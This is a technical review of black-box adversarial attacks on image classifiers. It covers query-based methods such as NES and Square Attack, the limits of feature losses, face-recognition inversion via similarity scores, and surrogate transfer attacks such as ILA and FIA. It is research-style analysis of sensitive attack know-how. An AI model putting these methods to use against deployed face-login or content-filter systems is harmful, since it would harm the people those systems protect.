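Attackers now need far fewer queries. Roith and colleagues reran NES on Inception-v3 and compared it with consensus-based optimisation, which moves a group of candidate perturbations towards a weighted average that favours the most successful ones. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) tested three other attacks on the same architecture. The table compares these results with the original NES figure. All of them use a bound of 0.05, and the medians cover successful attacks only.

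| Attack on Inception-v3 | Tested by | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES, coarse grid | Roith and colleagues | Any wrong label | 98.4% | 1,072 |
| Consensus-based, coarse grid | Roith and colleagues | Any wrong label | 98.5% | 120 |
| SimBA | Krone and colleagues | Any wrong label | 84.8% | 1,021 |
| RIBA | Krone and colleagues | Any wrong label | 99.2% | 66 |
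| Square Attack | Krone and colleagues | Any wrong label | 99.6% | 31 |

Only the first row of the table is for targeted attacks, so its 11,550 queries can't be compared directly with the 31 further down. Judging by the two NES rows, much of the drop probably comes from the easier goal and the coarser grid. For the same goal, Square Attack still needs about 35 times fewer queries than NES. Roith and colleagues found that consensus-based optimisation loses its advantage on harder, targeted ImageNet attacks, where it did worse than NES.

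Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It changes a random square of the picture by the largest allowed amount in each colour, queries the target, and keeps the change if the loss has improved. This suits the l-infinity bound, because a perturbation that uses the full allowance everywhere is usually the most effective. Some pictures need far more queries than the median, however. The average was 221, and the hardest 5% of pictures took 2,779 on average. The attack also starts from a pattern designed for convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, its median rose to 102 queries, while RIBA's was 79.

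Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, trains a tiny network to predict the loss that a perturbation will cause, and uses these predictions to choose the next query. The attacker trains this network from scratch for each image, using only the target's outputs, so it is not a surrogate in the usual sense. Krone and colleagues also tried RIBA on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers then available. It succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD with the true gradient, so lack of access to the weights did not seem to hold the attacker back there.

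Random search also did well in a broader comparison, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which tested 29 query-based attacks. Square Attack was the best of the random searches, and SignHunter was the best of the gradient estimators. SignHunter guesses the signs of the gradient directly, flips them in large blocks and then in smaller ones, and keeps each flip that helps. The only score-based attacks that did better overall combined queries with a surrogate model.

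Attacks still need far fewer queries when the attacker can see the scores. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence that distorts the scores, strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the latest argument against surrogates in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. They alter pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and apply NES and five other query attacks to the generator's internal representation of the picture instead of to the pixels. The eleven classifiers they tested originally got 89.4% of the pictures right on average. NES reduced this to 12.6% with at most 720 queries per picture, the best of the six query attacks reduced it to 12.1%, and the strongest surrogate attack reduced it to 17.7%.

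This gap is much narrower than the one Chen and colleagues found in 2017, and the comparison somewhat favors query attacks. The surrogate attacks sent no queries to the target, and their figure is an average over all the available surrogates, so an attacker who chose a surrogate well could do better. The changes have no pixel bound, so the numbers can't be compared with those in the table.

Every attack here relies on the attacker being able to compute the loss from what the target returns. Chen and colleagues describe ZOO as a general framework for any white-box attack that uses backpropagation, but they had to change the loss of the attack they imitated. The original loss was a difference between logits, which they count as internal information, so they used log probabilities instead. An attacker with a feature loss would need a similar substitute for h(x).

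## Why outputs do not give the value of a feature loss

Finite differences and NES need the value of the loss for each picture the attacker tries. The service never returns the value of a feature loss such as ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖², and the attacker cannot work it out from the service's answers alone. The attacker therefore cannot run either method on a feature loss, even though neither derivation depends on where the loss value comes from.

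### The missing measurement

The NES estimate is

ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) · Σᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The attacker chooses σ and the directions uᵢ, so only the 2n values of F are unknown. In Ilyas and colleagues' algorithm, each value takes one query and is the probability that the classifier returns for the chosen class. For any other output loss, the attacker computes L locally from the returned scores.

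For a feature loss, F(x) is the distance between h(x) and h(x_g), but the service returns g(h(x)). Fifty queries give the attacker fifty lists of scores and no feature distances, so the attacker cannot compute any of the bracketed terms in the sum. Finite differences have the same problem because they need the value of F after each single-pixel change. Random search methods such as Square Attack don't estimate a gradient, but they still need F to check whether each change has improved the loss.

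Papers on query attacks include this restriction in their definitions. *Dashed Line Defense* gives the attacker access only to the output scores, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes query attacks as typically optimising a loss that uses only the model's outputs.

### Feature changes that leave the scores alone

The scores depend on the features, so an attacker might hope to steer the features indirectly through an output loss. The chain rule limits how far this can go. Suppose h(x) contains H activations and the service returns K scores. The gradient of an output loss is then

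∇ₓL = J_hᵀ · J_gᵀ · (∂L/∂f)

The last factor contains K numbers, the rates at which the loss changes with each score. J_g is the K × H matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations, and J_h contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. Multiplying J_gᵀ by the K numbers gives a weighted sum of the K rows of J_g. Choosing a different loss changes the weights but not the rows, so the gradient of any output loss with respect to the activations is a combination of at most K independent directions.

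The gradient of the feature loss is 2 J_hᵀ (h(x) − h(x_g)). The gap between the two feature lists, h(x) − h(x_g), replaces the weighted sum and can point in any direction in the H-dimensional feature space. Part of the gap may lie within the K directions that affect the scores. A small change in the features along the rest of the gap leaves the scores unchanged, so the attacker's queries cannot detect it.

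Caffenet, the classifier in the car-and-dog feature-matching example, has 4,096 activations in layer FC7 and 1,000 classes. At least 3,096 independent directions in feature space therefore have no effect on the logits. Because only a linear layer lies between FC7 and the logits, even large moves in these directions leave the output of g unchanged. A service that returns probabilities gives information about at most 999 directions, because the probabilities must add up to one, and a service that returns five scores gives information about at most five.

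Logit matching is probably the closest an attacker can get to feature matching with an output loss. If W is the weight matrix of that linear layer, the attacker minimises ‖W h(x′) − W h(x_g)‖², whose gradient with respect to the features is

2 WᵀW ( h(x′) − h(x_g) )

The factor WᵀW removes any part of the feature gap that W maps to zero, so the loss reaches zero once the logits match, even if the features are still far apart. That is enough against the noise test in *The Odds are Odd*, which uses only logits, but a detector that uses FC7 could still pick up the difference.

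The same count applies to pixels. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) point out in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* that, if a network is treated as linear around the current picture, the gradients of its class scores span all the input directions to which it responds. Inception-v3 has at most 1,000 such directions out of 268,203. An attacker who wants a wrong label can save queries by ignoring the other directions, but one with a feature loss may need some of them.

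The argument so far applies to small changes to one picture. The K directions differ between pictures because different ReLU units are active, so an attacker who queries many pictures sees more than K directions in total. But even the answers to every possible query would not determine the features.

### Two networks with the same answers

Take two small networks, each with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one score.

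Network A has features (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)) and score h₁ + h₂.

Network B has features (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(10·x₂)) and score h₁ + 0.1·h₂.

Because ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, ReLU(10·x₂) equals 10·ReLU(x₂). The factor 0.1 in B's score cancels the 10, so both networks compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and return the same output for every query.

Suppose the attacker wants to match the features of the guide input (2, 0) and has two candidates, (1, 1) and (0, 0). In A, the features of (1, 1) are (1, 1), and their squared distance to the guide's features is (1 − 2)² + (1 − 0)² = 2. In B, the features of (1, 1) are (1, 10), and the squared distance is (1 − 2)² + (10 − 0)² = 101. The candidate (0, 0) has features (0, 0) in both networks, at a squared distance of 4 from the guide's features.

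| Input | Score in both | Features in A | Features in B | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the guide | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 2 | 101 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The attacker should choose (1, 1) if the target is A and (0, 0) if it is B. The attacker can't determine from the scores which network is the target, so no calculation based on the scores alone can pick the right candidate in both cases. Logit matching would select (1, 1) in both cases, because that candidate's score equals the guide's.

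The feature loss also has different gradients in the two networks. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−2, 2) in A and (−2, 200) in B. A PGD step uses only the signs, so it would be the same for both. The signs agree because each feature here depends on a single input, but in real networks many features depend on the same pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises one feature that is already 1 too high and lowers another that is 0.5 too high, at the same rate. The pixel's derivative is then proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the attacker should darken it. In a network that stores the second feature at ten times the scale, the derivative is proportional to 1 − 100 · 0.5 = −49, so the attacker should brighten it.

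### How much freedom the features have

Network B is an example of a general rule. In any ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free factor for every hidden neuron, so a layer of 4,096 ReLU units has 4,096 scales that the outputs do not determine.

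Rescaling fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, but the argument doesn't depend on ReLU. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists other changes that preserve the output exactly. One is to copy a neuron and split its outgoing weights between the copies. If the second neuron in network A appears four times, each with an outgoing weight of 0.25, the score stays the same, but the squared distance from (1, 1) to the guide rises from 2 to 1 + 4 = 5. The candidate (0, 0) is still at 4, so it is now nearer. Another change is to add neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weight, whose activations count towards a feature distance but don't affect the scores.

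Reordering a network's neurons or rotating its whole feature space leaves every distance between features unchanged. To study how attacks on the activations themselves transfer, Gupta and colleagues consider a more general pair of networks. The second network has the first's features multiplied by an invertible matrix, and its final linear layer undoes the multiplication. If the matrix stretches the space, the distances in the two networks generally differ.

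An attacker could use a distance that ignores scale, such as the Mahalanobis distance. It adjusts for how much the features normally vary, so it would give the same values in A and B. But it would still count neurons with no outgoing weight, and the attacker would still need h(x) to compute it.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) found that two networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function while the inner products between their features are nearly uncorrelated across the two networks. These inner products, computed for every pair of inputs in a set, determine all the distances between the inputs' features.

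They also prove that, for ReLU networks and a set of P pictures in general position, the correlation with any chosen reference pattern can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 while the function stays the same. This requires at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more hidden neurons than the smallest network that computes the function, or 44 extra neurons for ten pictures. Large networks usually have more neurons than they need, although the theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

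Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training digits, laid out as a picture, showed two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training digit. They did not require the scores to stay the same, so the result is most relevant to an attacker who sees only labels.

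### What assumptions about training can add

Real networks come from ordinary training, which may favour some features over others. An attacker could use this knowledge to guess which of the networks that give the same outputs is the target.

An attacker could plausibly assume that training keeps the weights small. In the example, the squares of the weights add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 in network A and 1 + 100 + 1 + 0.01 = 102.01 in network B, so the attacker would guess A. Theiss and colleagues show that this reasoning applies more generally. Under certain conditions, all the one-hidden-layer networks that compute a function in the same basic way with the smallest possible weights have the same feature distances, whatever their width. Braun and colleagues found a similar result for two-layer networks without nonlinear functions. The networks that best tolerate noise in their weights all have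 the same feature distances on the training data, while tolerance to noise in the inputs leaves the distances largely undetermined.

These results suggest that outputs can carry some information about features, but they don't give the attacker the value of the feature loss. The attacker has to assume that the owner's training found the right kind of solution, and to apply the rule they also need to know what the hidden neurons compute, which queries may reveal in some cases. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), an attacker can often reconstruct a ReLU network up to the order and scale of its neurons. The attacker still couldn't distinguish A from B without an assumption about the weights.

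### Why more queries do not help

More queries help an attacker who has only coarse information. When Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker only labels instead of scores, the median targeted attack took about 234 times as many queries, but most attacks still succeeded because labels contain some information about the loss.

An attacker may be unable to determine a feature loss no matter how many queries they make. Even a complete record of outputs for every possible picture would be the same for network A and network B. A better estimator doesn't change this, since it only makes better use of loss values the attacker already has. For example, RIBA's loss-predicting network would have no training data without measured feature losses.

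The attacker can use queries to optimise a different objective, such as logit matching, and hope that the features also come to match. They may match closely on a particular network, but the attacker cannot check this from the scores.

### Services that return features

This limit does not apply when the model outputs the features themselves. Many companies sell access to embedding models, which turn an input into a list of numbers that customers use for search or classification. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google model that does this for text, images, video, audio and documents. The model returns 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation.

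An attacker can send the guide picture to such a service once and store its embedding. Each later query returns the embedding of an altered picture, and the attacker computes its distance from the stored embedding locally. The attacker can therefore measure F, so NES works as it does for any output loss. The attack can also affect classifiers or search tools built on those embeddings. The attacker still cannot observe the layers below the embedding.

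The term "black-box" doesn't specify what queries return. For example, *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) studies how to reconstruct pictures from their features in a black-box setting where the attacker doesn't see the parameters or gradients of h, but queries do return h(x).

### Similarity scores

Some services, such as Amazon's Rekognition, return a comparison between features but not the features themselves. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* documentation describes how the service turns each of two faces into a "face vector", compares the vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100.

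Face recognition systems typically scale their feature vectors to length one and compare them by cosine similarity, which for such vectors is the inner product. The squared distance then follows directly:

‖h(x) − h(x_g)‖² = 2 − 2 · h(x)·h(x_g)

A cosine similarity of 0.6, for example, means a squared distance of 0.8. The attacker gets the value of the feature loss from a single query, without seeing either feature vector.

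Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, used this to reconstruct the faces of people enrolled in a system. They described a face by 1,024 numbers instead of its pixels and usually started from an average face. At each step they changed the face slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compared the two similarity scores, and adjusted the face accordingly. Apart from a constant factor, this is the NES estimator with a single pair of queries. They made ten runs of 500 steps each and continued the best one for another 15,000 steps, using about 40,000 queries per face in total.

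The test replaced one photograph in each matching pair of a standard collection with a reconstruction. ArcFace, the attacked network, judged pairs with 99.78% accuracy, compared with 99.83% with real photographs. FaceNet, which was not attacked, reached 92.23%, compared with 99.18%. The experiment shows that a random-direction estimator can optimise a feature loss once the service returns the value of that loss. It doesn't show how well a small perturbation would work, because the reconstructed faces did not have to stay close to any starting picture.

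An attacker can learn even more from a service that compares any two pictures. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects the cosine similarities of many pairs in a matrix S. If the columns of A are the unknown feature vectors, then S = AᵀA, and a standard matrix decomposition finds a matrix L with LᵀL = S. The columns of L are the true features except for an unknown rotation.

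If two faces have a similarity of 0.6, for example, the attacker can place the first at (1, 0) and the second at (0.6, 0.8). The true vectors may point elsewhere, but the squared distance between them is also 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. The attacker places a new face by comparing it with enough faces whose positions are already fixed.

The rotation doesn't matter because it preserves distances, unlike the rescaling that separates networks A and B. For features with d numbers, the attacker needs d reference faces with linearly independent features and d(d − 1)/2 comparisons between them, which is 130,816 comparisons if d is 512. The attacker can then evaluate any loss that depends only on distances and inner products between features. Paik and colleagues report that their whole attack costs at most $100 at Amazon's prices.

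### Accept-or-reject verdicts

A login system based on face recognition may return only "accept" or "reject". It accepts a picture if the distance between the picture's features and the stored ones is below a threshold τ. A detector that rejects pictures with unusual activations similarly compares some other statistic with a threshold. Both verdicts depend on the features, so the attacker gets some information about them, but only one bit per query.

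They can try to extend it as a label-only attacker would. They can test the midpoint between an accepted picture and a rejected one, keep the half in which the verdict changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate a boundary to within a thousandth of the original gap. The attacker then has a picture for which the statistic approximately equals τ, but still knows neither τ nor the features.

An attacker could also send 50 noisy copies of a picture and score it by the share of copies the system accepts. Near the decision boundary, this share changes gradually, so NES can use it to estimate a gradient. Far from the boundary, the system accepts all the copies or none, and the estimated gradient is zero.

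Login systems often allow too few attempts for this. Paik and colleagues assume a limit of a few tens of attempts and test budgets of 5 to 30, so the attacker would run out before finishing a single score from 50 copies. A content filter that anyone can query thousands of times offers much less protection. If the attacker only wants to pass the filter, its verdict is also the information they need, though it would not help them match a particular guide picture.

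### Using NES with full access to the model

Researchers also use NES on models they have full access to, usually because some layer is hard to differentiate. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network whose logits are rounded to very fine steps. The exact gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change to the image leaves the rounded logits the same. Finite differences over a longer distance can still estimate the slope.

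One of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues tested does something similar on purpose by replacing ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A very small change to the picture can alter which activations survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus and its gradient poorly predicts how it will change. They averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The defence's reported accuracy under attack was 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial examples. Their attack reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

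NES and finite differences can optimise a feature loss instead of an output loss if someone supplies its values. For example, an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can read h(x) at every probe and put the feature distance into the NES formula.

### Changing features without choosing them

An attacker who cannot set a feature loss must still change the features to change the label, because unchanged features would give the same label. In the Caffenet tests described earlier, even ordinary label attacks moved the FC7 features a long way.

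The attacker cannot control where the features go. Suppose they start from (1, 1) in the two-network example and want a higher score. The gradient of the score is (1, 1) in both networks, and NES would estimate it correctly from queries. A step to (1.5, 1.5) raises both scores from 2 to 3. The features move from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) in network A, and from (1, 10) to (1.5, 15) in network B. The squared distance to the guide's features rises from 2 to 2.5 in A and from 101 to 225.25 in B, but the attacker sees only the score of 3.

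## The case for a surrogate: exact gradients of a substitute

An attacker with full access to a second model, called a surrogate, can read its hidden activations and backpropagate from them. If the surrogate does the same task as the target, the attacker can optimise an image for a feature loss entirely on the surrogate and then send it to the target. Supporters see this as the practical way to use a feature loss, because the surrogate provides the internal values missing from the target's outputs.

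Other objections apply to query attacks in general. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) points out that finite differences and NES need many queries, which makes an attack slow and may expose it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, doubt that real services would allow so many. These objections are weaker now that the best query attacks often need only dozens of queries, but the main argument for a surrogate does not depend on them.

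### The procedure

The attacker obtains a surrogate, chooses one of its hidden layers, and defines a loss L that depends on h_s(x′), the layer's features for the perturbed picture x′. Backpropagation through the surrogate gives the exact gradient of L, which PGD uses to change the picture, as in a white-box attack.

Most of the attacks below also use momentum. Instead of the latest gradient alone, the attacker follows a running total:

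gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The picture then keeps changing in the directions that successive gradients share. Wang and colleagues set μ to 1, which weights all past steps equally, and take ten steps within a bound of 16 brightness levels.

All the features in the loss come from the surrogate, including those of the guide picture if there is one. The two models can therefore have different layers and different numbers of activations. The attacker only hopes that the finished picture will have a similar effect on the target.

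### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker with no suitable model can train one by querying the target for labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a handwritten-digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted. They could see only the predicted label for each input.

They started with 150 digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a small network on the answers. So few examples say little about where the target switches from one label to another, and queries with random noise did not produce a usable surrogate. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the surrogate itself to choose the next queries:

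S_new = S ∪ { x + λ · sign( ∇ₓ F_label(x) ) : x in S }

S is the current training set, and F_label is the surrogate's score for the label the target gave picture x. The attacker makes a new picture from each one in S by shifting it in the direction in which that score changes fastest. The attacker then asks the target to label the new pictures, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The new labels show whether the shift changes the target's answer too.

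The training set doubles each round, so n starting pictures and ρ rounds take about n · 2^ρ queries. Six rounds take 9,600 queries for the 150 digits and 6,400 for a second set of 100 digits that the researchers drew on a trackpad. To slow the growth, an attacker can let the set double for the first σ rounds and then make new pictures from only κ randomly chosen ones per round, which takes n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ) queries. With 100 pictures, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds would take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

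The surrogate built from the 150 digits was 81% accurate and the one built from the hand-drawn digits was 67% accurate, compared with about 95% for the target. The target still misclassified 84.24% of the pictures computed on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those computed on the second. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very large by current standards. With simpler surrogates, Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the pictures.

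They concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect. That seems to understate the effect, because the attack's success rate against another digit classifier ranged from 43% to 76% across nine surrogate architectures, and the most successful one was the same as the target's.

Papernot and colleagues used an output loss. An attacker could also use a feature loss with such a surrogate, but the training only makes the surrogate's labels resemble the target's. Even identical scores do not guarantee similar features, as in the example of networks A and B.

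### Using models that already exist

Today an attacker can usually download a surrogate instead of training one, because researchers publish trained image classifiers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, downloaded theirs from PyTorch's standard collection, which takes no queries to the target. The attacker has to assume that the target does the same task as the surrogate. In these experiments, the two had also been trained on the same dataset, ImageNet.

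Small public models can make better surrogates than large ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, pictures computed on VGG-16, a relatively simple network, fooled each of six other ordinary classifiers at least 92% of the time. The same attack computed on the larger Inception-ResNet-v2 succeeded 69% to 81% of the time. They suggest that a larger model makes it easier for the attack to find a solution that works only on that model. But small models are not better for every attack. When Inkawhich and colleagues tried to make classifiers output particular labels, VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, was by far the worst of their three surrogates, with an average success rate of 2.3%.

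An attacker who cannot tell which public model will work as a surrogate may use several. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest in which attackers could not probe the target, describes the reasoning that a picture that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool another one. The attacker adds up the models' losses and follows the gradient of the sum. With a feature loss, each term in the sum is computed from a hidden layer of a different model.

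An ensemble also requires no queries, but it needs more computation and may add little if one of its members is already a good surrogate. Wang and colleagues attacked five classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Attacks with their feature loss succeeded 71% to 88% of the time using VGG-16 alone and 76% to 91% using an ensemble of four networks.

### Copying only the shallow layers

Sometimes no public model does the target's task, and the attacker can neither query the target nor get its training data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a few sample pictures are still enough for an attack. The early layers of a network detect simple patterns, such as edges, and earlier research had found that a network can learn similar early layers from very little data. The attacker can use these layers alone, because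 a feature loss at an early layer doesn't depend on the layers after it.

They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on 1,000 pictures, one for each ImageNet class on average, and kept only its shallow layers, written φ. As in a feature adversary, the attack reduces the distance d between φ(x′) and the features φ(x_g) of a guide picture from another class.

The copied layers still differ from the target's, and the attacker cannot measure by how much. Sun and colleagues handle this by treating a difference in weights as a disturbance of the input. Suppose the surrogate's first layer multiplies a pixel by 2 and the target's multiplies it by 2.2. The target then computes 2.2x, which equals 2 · (1.1x), so the surrogate would give the same result for a picture 10% brighter. Small unknown differences in the weights thus correspond to small unknown changes to the picture, and the attacker can prepare for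 the worst of them:

minimise over x′ the maximum over Δ_s, Δ_g of d( φ(x_g + Δ_g), φ(x′ + Δ_s) )

The inner step searches for the small perturbations that push the two feature vectors furthest apart, and the outer step adjusts x′ to keep the vectors close despite those perturbations.

Seven ImageNet classifiers had an average accuracy of 67.0% on the clean images. Attacking the deep layers of the small-data surrogate with PGD reduced this to 50.3%, attacking the shallow layers reduced it to 26.7%, and adding the worst-case correction reduced it to 17.4%. PGD on a surrogate trained with the whole ImageNet training set reduced it to 14.3%, only about three points lower. These attacks were untargeted, so the results do not show whether attacking shallow layers is enough to make a classifier output a chosen label.

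| Way to obtain a surrogate | What the attacker needs | Target queries before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the target's labels | A few pictures of each class | 6,400 or 9,600 in the MetaMind tests |
| Download a public model | A published model for the same task | None |
| Combine several public models | Several such models | None |
| Train only for the shallow layers | About 1,000 pictures in the ImageNet tests | None |

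Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogate once and used it to alter 10,000 digits, which works out at less than one training query per digit.

### Matching the features of another class

With a surrogate in hand, the attacker still has to decide where its features should go. For a targeted attack, the obvious destination is a picture of the target class. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built their Activation Attack on this idea:

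minimise ‖h_s(x′) − h_s(x_g)‖₂

This is essentially the loss of a feature adversary, computed on the surrogate. Its expected advantage over an output loss is that it makes the picture's features resemble those of the other class, instead of merely moving the picture across the surrogate's own boundary between two labels.

A single picture describes a class poorly, though. A guide picture of a goose also has a particular background, pose and lighting, and minimizing the loss means matching the features of all of them. The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of guide and was low on ImageNet.

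Inkawhich and colleagues therefore replaced the guide with a model of the whole class in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. For each class of interest they trained a small network that takes the surrogate's features at one layer and returns p(c | h_s(x)), the probability that they come from a picture of class c. The attack then solves

maximise p(c | h_s(x′)) + η · ‖h_s(x′) − h_s(x)‖₂ / ‖h_s(x)‖₂

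The first term rewards any features typical of the target class, so the attacker no longer has to copy one example. The second rewards distance from the original features, because traces of the original class may otherwise determine the label. The small networks need labelled training pictures, and attacking all 1,000 ImageNet classes from one layer takes 1,000 such networks.

An output-loss attack with momentum produced the chosen label in 2.2% of attempts, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the target, and a bound of 16 brightness levels. Using the class-probability term alone raised this to 18.1%, and using both terms together raised it to 30.9%.

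*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents the next version, which sums this loss over up to five layers and can include the cross-entropy loss at the output. With the two models' roles reversed, one layer gave 19.4%, five layers gave 38.6%, and five layers with cross-entropy gave 57.9%. An output loss alone gave 3.0%. The surrogate's output therefore seems to help when the attacker combines it with hidden features, though it does badly alone.

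### Enlarging an existing perturbation

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) needs neither a guide picture nor a model of a class. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an adversarial example x_b that another attack has already computed on the surrogate. They treat the change it causes in the features as a hint about a useful direction:

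d_b = h_s(x_b) − h_s(x)

d = h_s(x′) − h_s(x)

L = −d · d_b

Minimising L makes the new feature change d as long as possible in the direction of d_b. This should help transfer because adversarial examples transfer much better than random noise, so their direction must be roughly right, and because larger perturbations generally transfer better. Enlarging a perturbation in pixel space makes it more visible, but the attacker can often enlarge the feature change without exceeding the pixel bound, since two perturbations within the same bound can change the features by very different amounts.

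Suppose a surrogate takes two pixel values and computes two features, h₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁ + x₂. The original picture is (0, 0), and each pixel value may change by at most 1. An ordinary attack has produced x_b = (1, −1). Its features are (2, 1), so d_b = (2, 1), with length 2.24.

ILA starts again from the original picture, where d = (0, 0). The gradient of L with respect to the features is −d_b = (−2, −1). Backpropagation turns this into a gradient for each pixel value:

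- x₁: 3 · (−2) + 2 · (−1) = −8
- x₂: 1 · (−2) + 1 · (−1) = −3

The attacker moves against the gradient, so both pixel values rise. With a step size of 0.5, the picture becomes (0.5, 0.5) and its features become (2, 1.5). The product d · d_b is now 2 · 2 + 1.5 · 1 = 5.5, compared with 5 for x_b, so ILA has reached a larger product than the original attack with half of the permitted pixel change.

A second step reaches (1, 1), with features (4, 3). The length of the feature change is now 5 instead of 2.24, and its direction is almost the same as d_b's (cosine 0.98).

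The enlargement can weaken the attack on the surrogate. If the surrogate's output loss is 5h₁ − 6h₂, an ordinary attack chooses (1, −1), which raises the loss by 4, while the ILA picture raises it by only 2. Something similar happened in experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a momentum attack as the starting point. ILA left ResNet-18 with 11.3% accuracy, compared with 5.7% under the original attack, but it reduced the accuracy of two other networks further, from 35.1% to 30.4% for DenseNet-121 and from 45.1% to 37.7% for GoogLeNet.

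Huang and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards length and direction separately:

L = −α · ‖d‖ / ‖d_b‖ − cos(d, d_b)

A larger α allows a larger feature change but lets its direction differ more from d_b. With the best α, this loss outperformed the simpler one, but the best α was different for each model, so an attacker who cannot test on the target may prefer the simpler loss.

How well ILA works depends on its hint. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that examples from about the tenth step of an iterative attack made better hints than those from later steps, although the later examples transferred better when used directly. They think the earlier examples fit the surrogate less closely. Their method uses every step. It fits weights w so that w · dₜ predicts the output loss at step t, where dₜ is the feature change at that step, and then maximises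 d · w. With only the final step, this reduces to ILA.

### Weighting features by importance

A large change to the surrogate's features may still have little effect on the target model if it falls on activations that matter only to the surrogate. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that other networks ignore. An attack that distorts all features alike will also distort the features that encode these patterns.

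Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) gives each activation a weight. The gradient of the correct class's logit z_y with respect to an activation shows how strongly that activation supports the correct answer, but the gradient for a single picture is noisy. FIA therefore averages over N copies of the picture, each with a random set of pixels blacked out by a mask Mₙ:

w = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂z_y(x ⊙ Mₙ) / ∂h_s

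The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and C scales w to length one. Wang and colleagues used 30 copies and usually dropped 30% of the pixels. The attack then solves

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · h_s(x′)ᵢ

which lowers the activations that support the correct class and raises those that count against it.

Suppose one activation has gradients of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 on three masked copies of an image, and another has gradients of 1.5, −1.2 and −0.3. The first averages 1.0 and the second averages 0, even though the second has the largest single gradient. The idea is that a dog's shape remains recognizable when some pixels are masked, so activations that respond to it have steadier gradients across the copies than those that respond to incidental detail.

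With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled Inception-v4 83.5% of the time, compared with 60.3% for a loss that only maximised the distance from the original features and 42.4% for the earlier Feature Disruptive Attack. Wang and colleagues also found that averaged weights worked much better on every target than weights from the unmasked picture alone.

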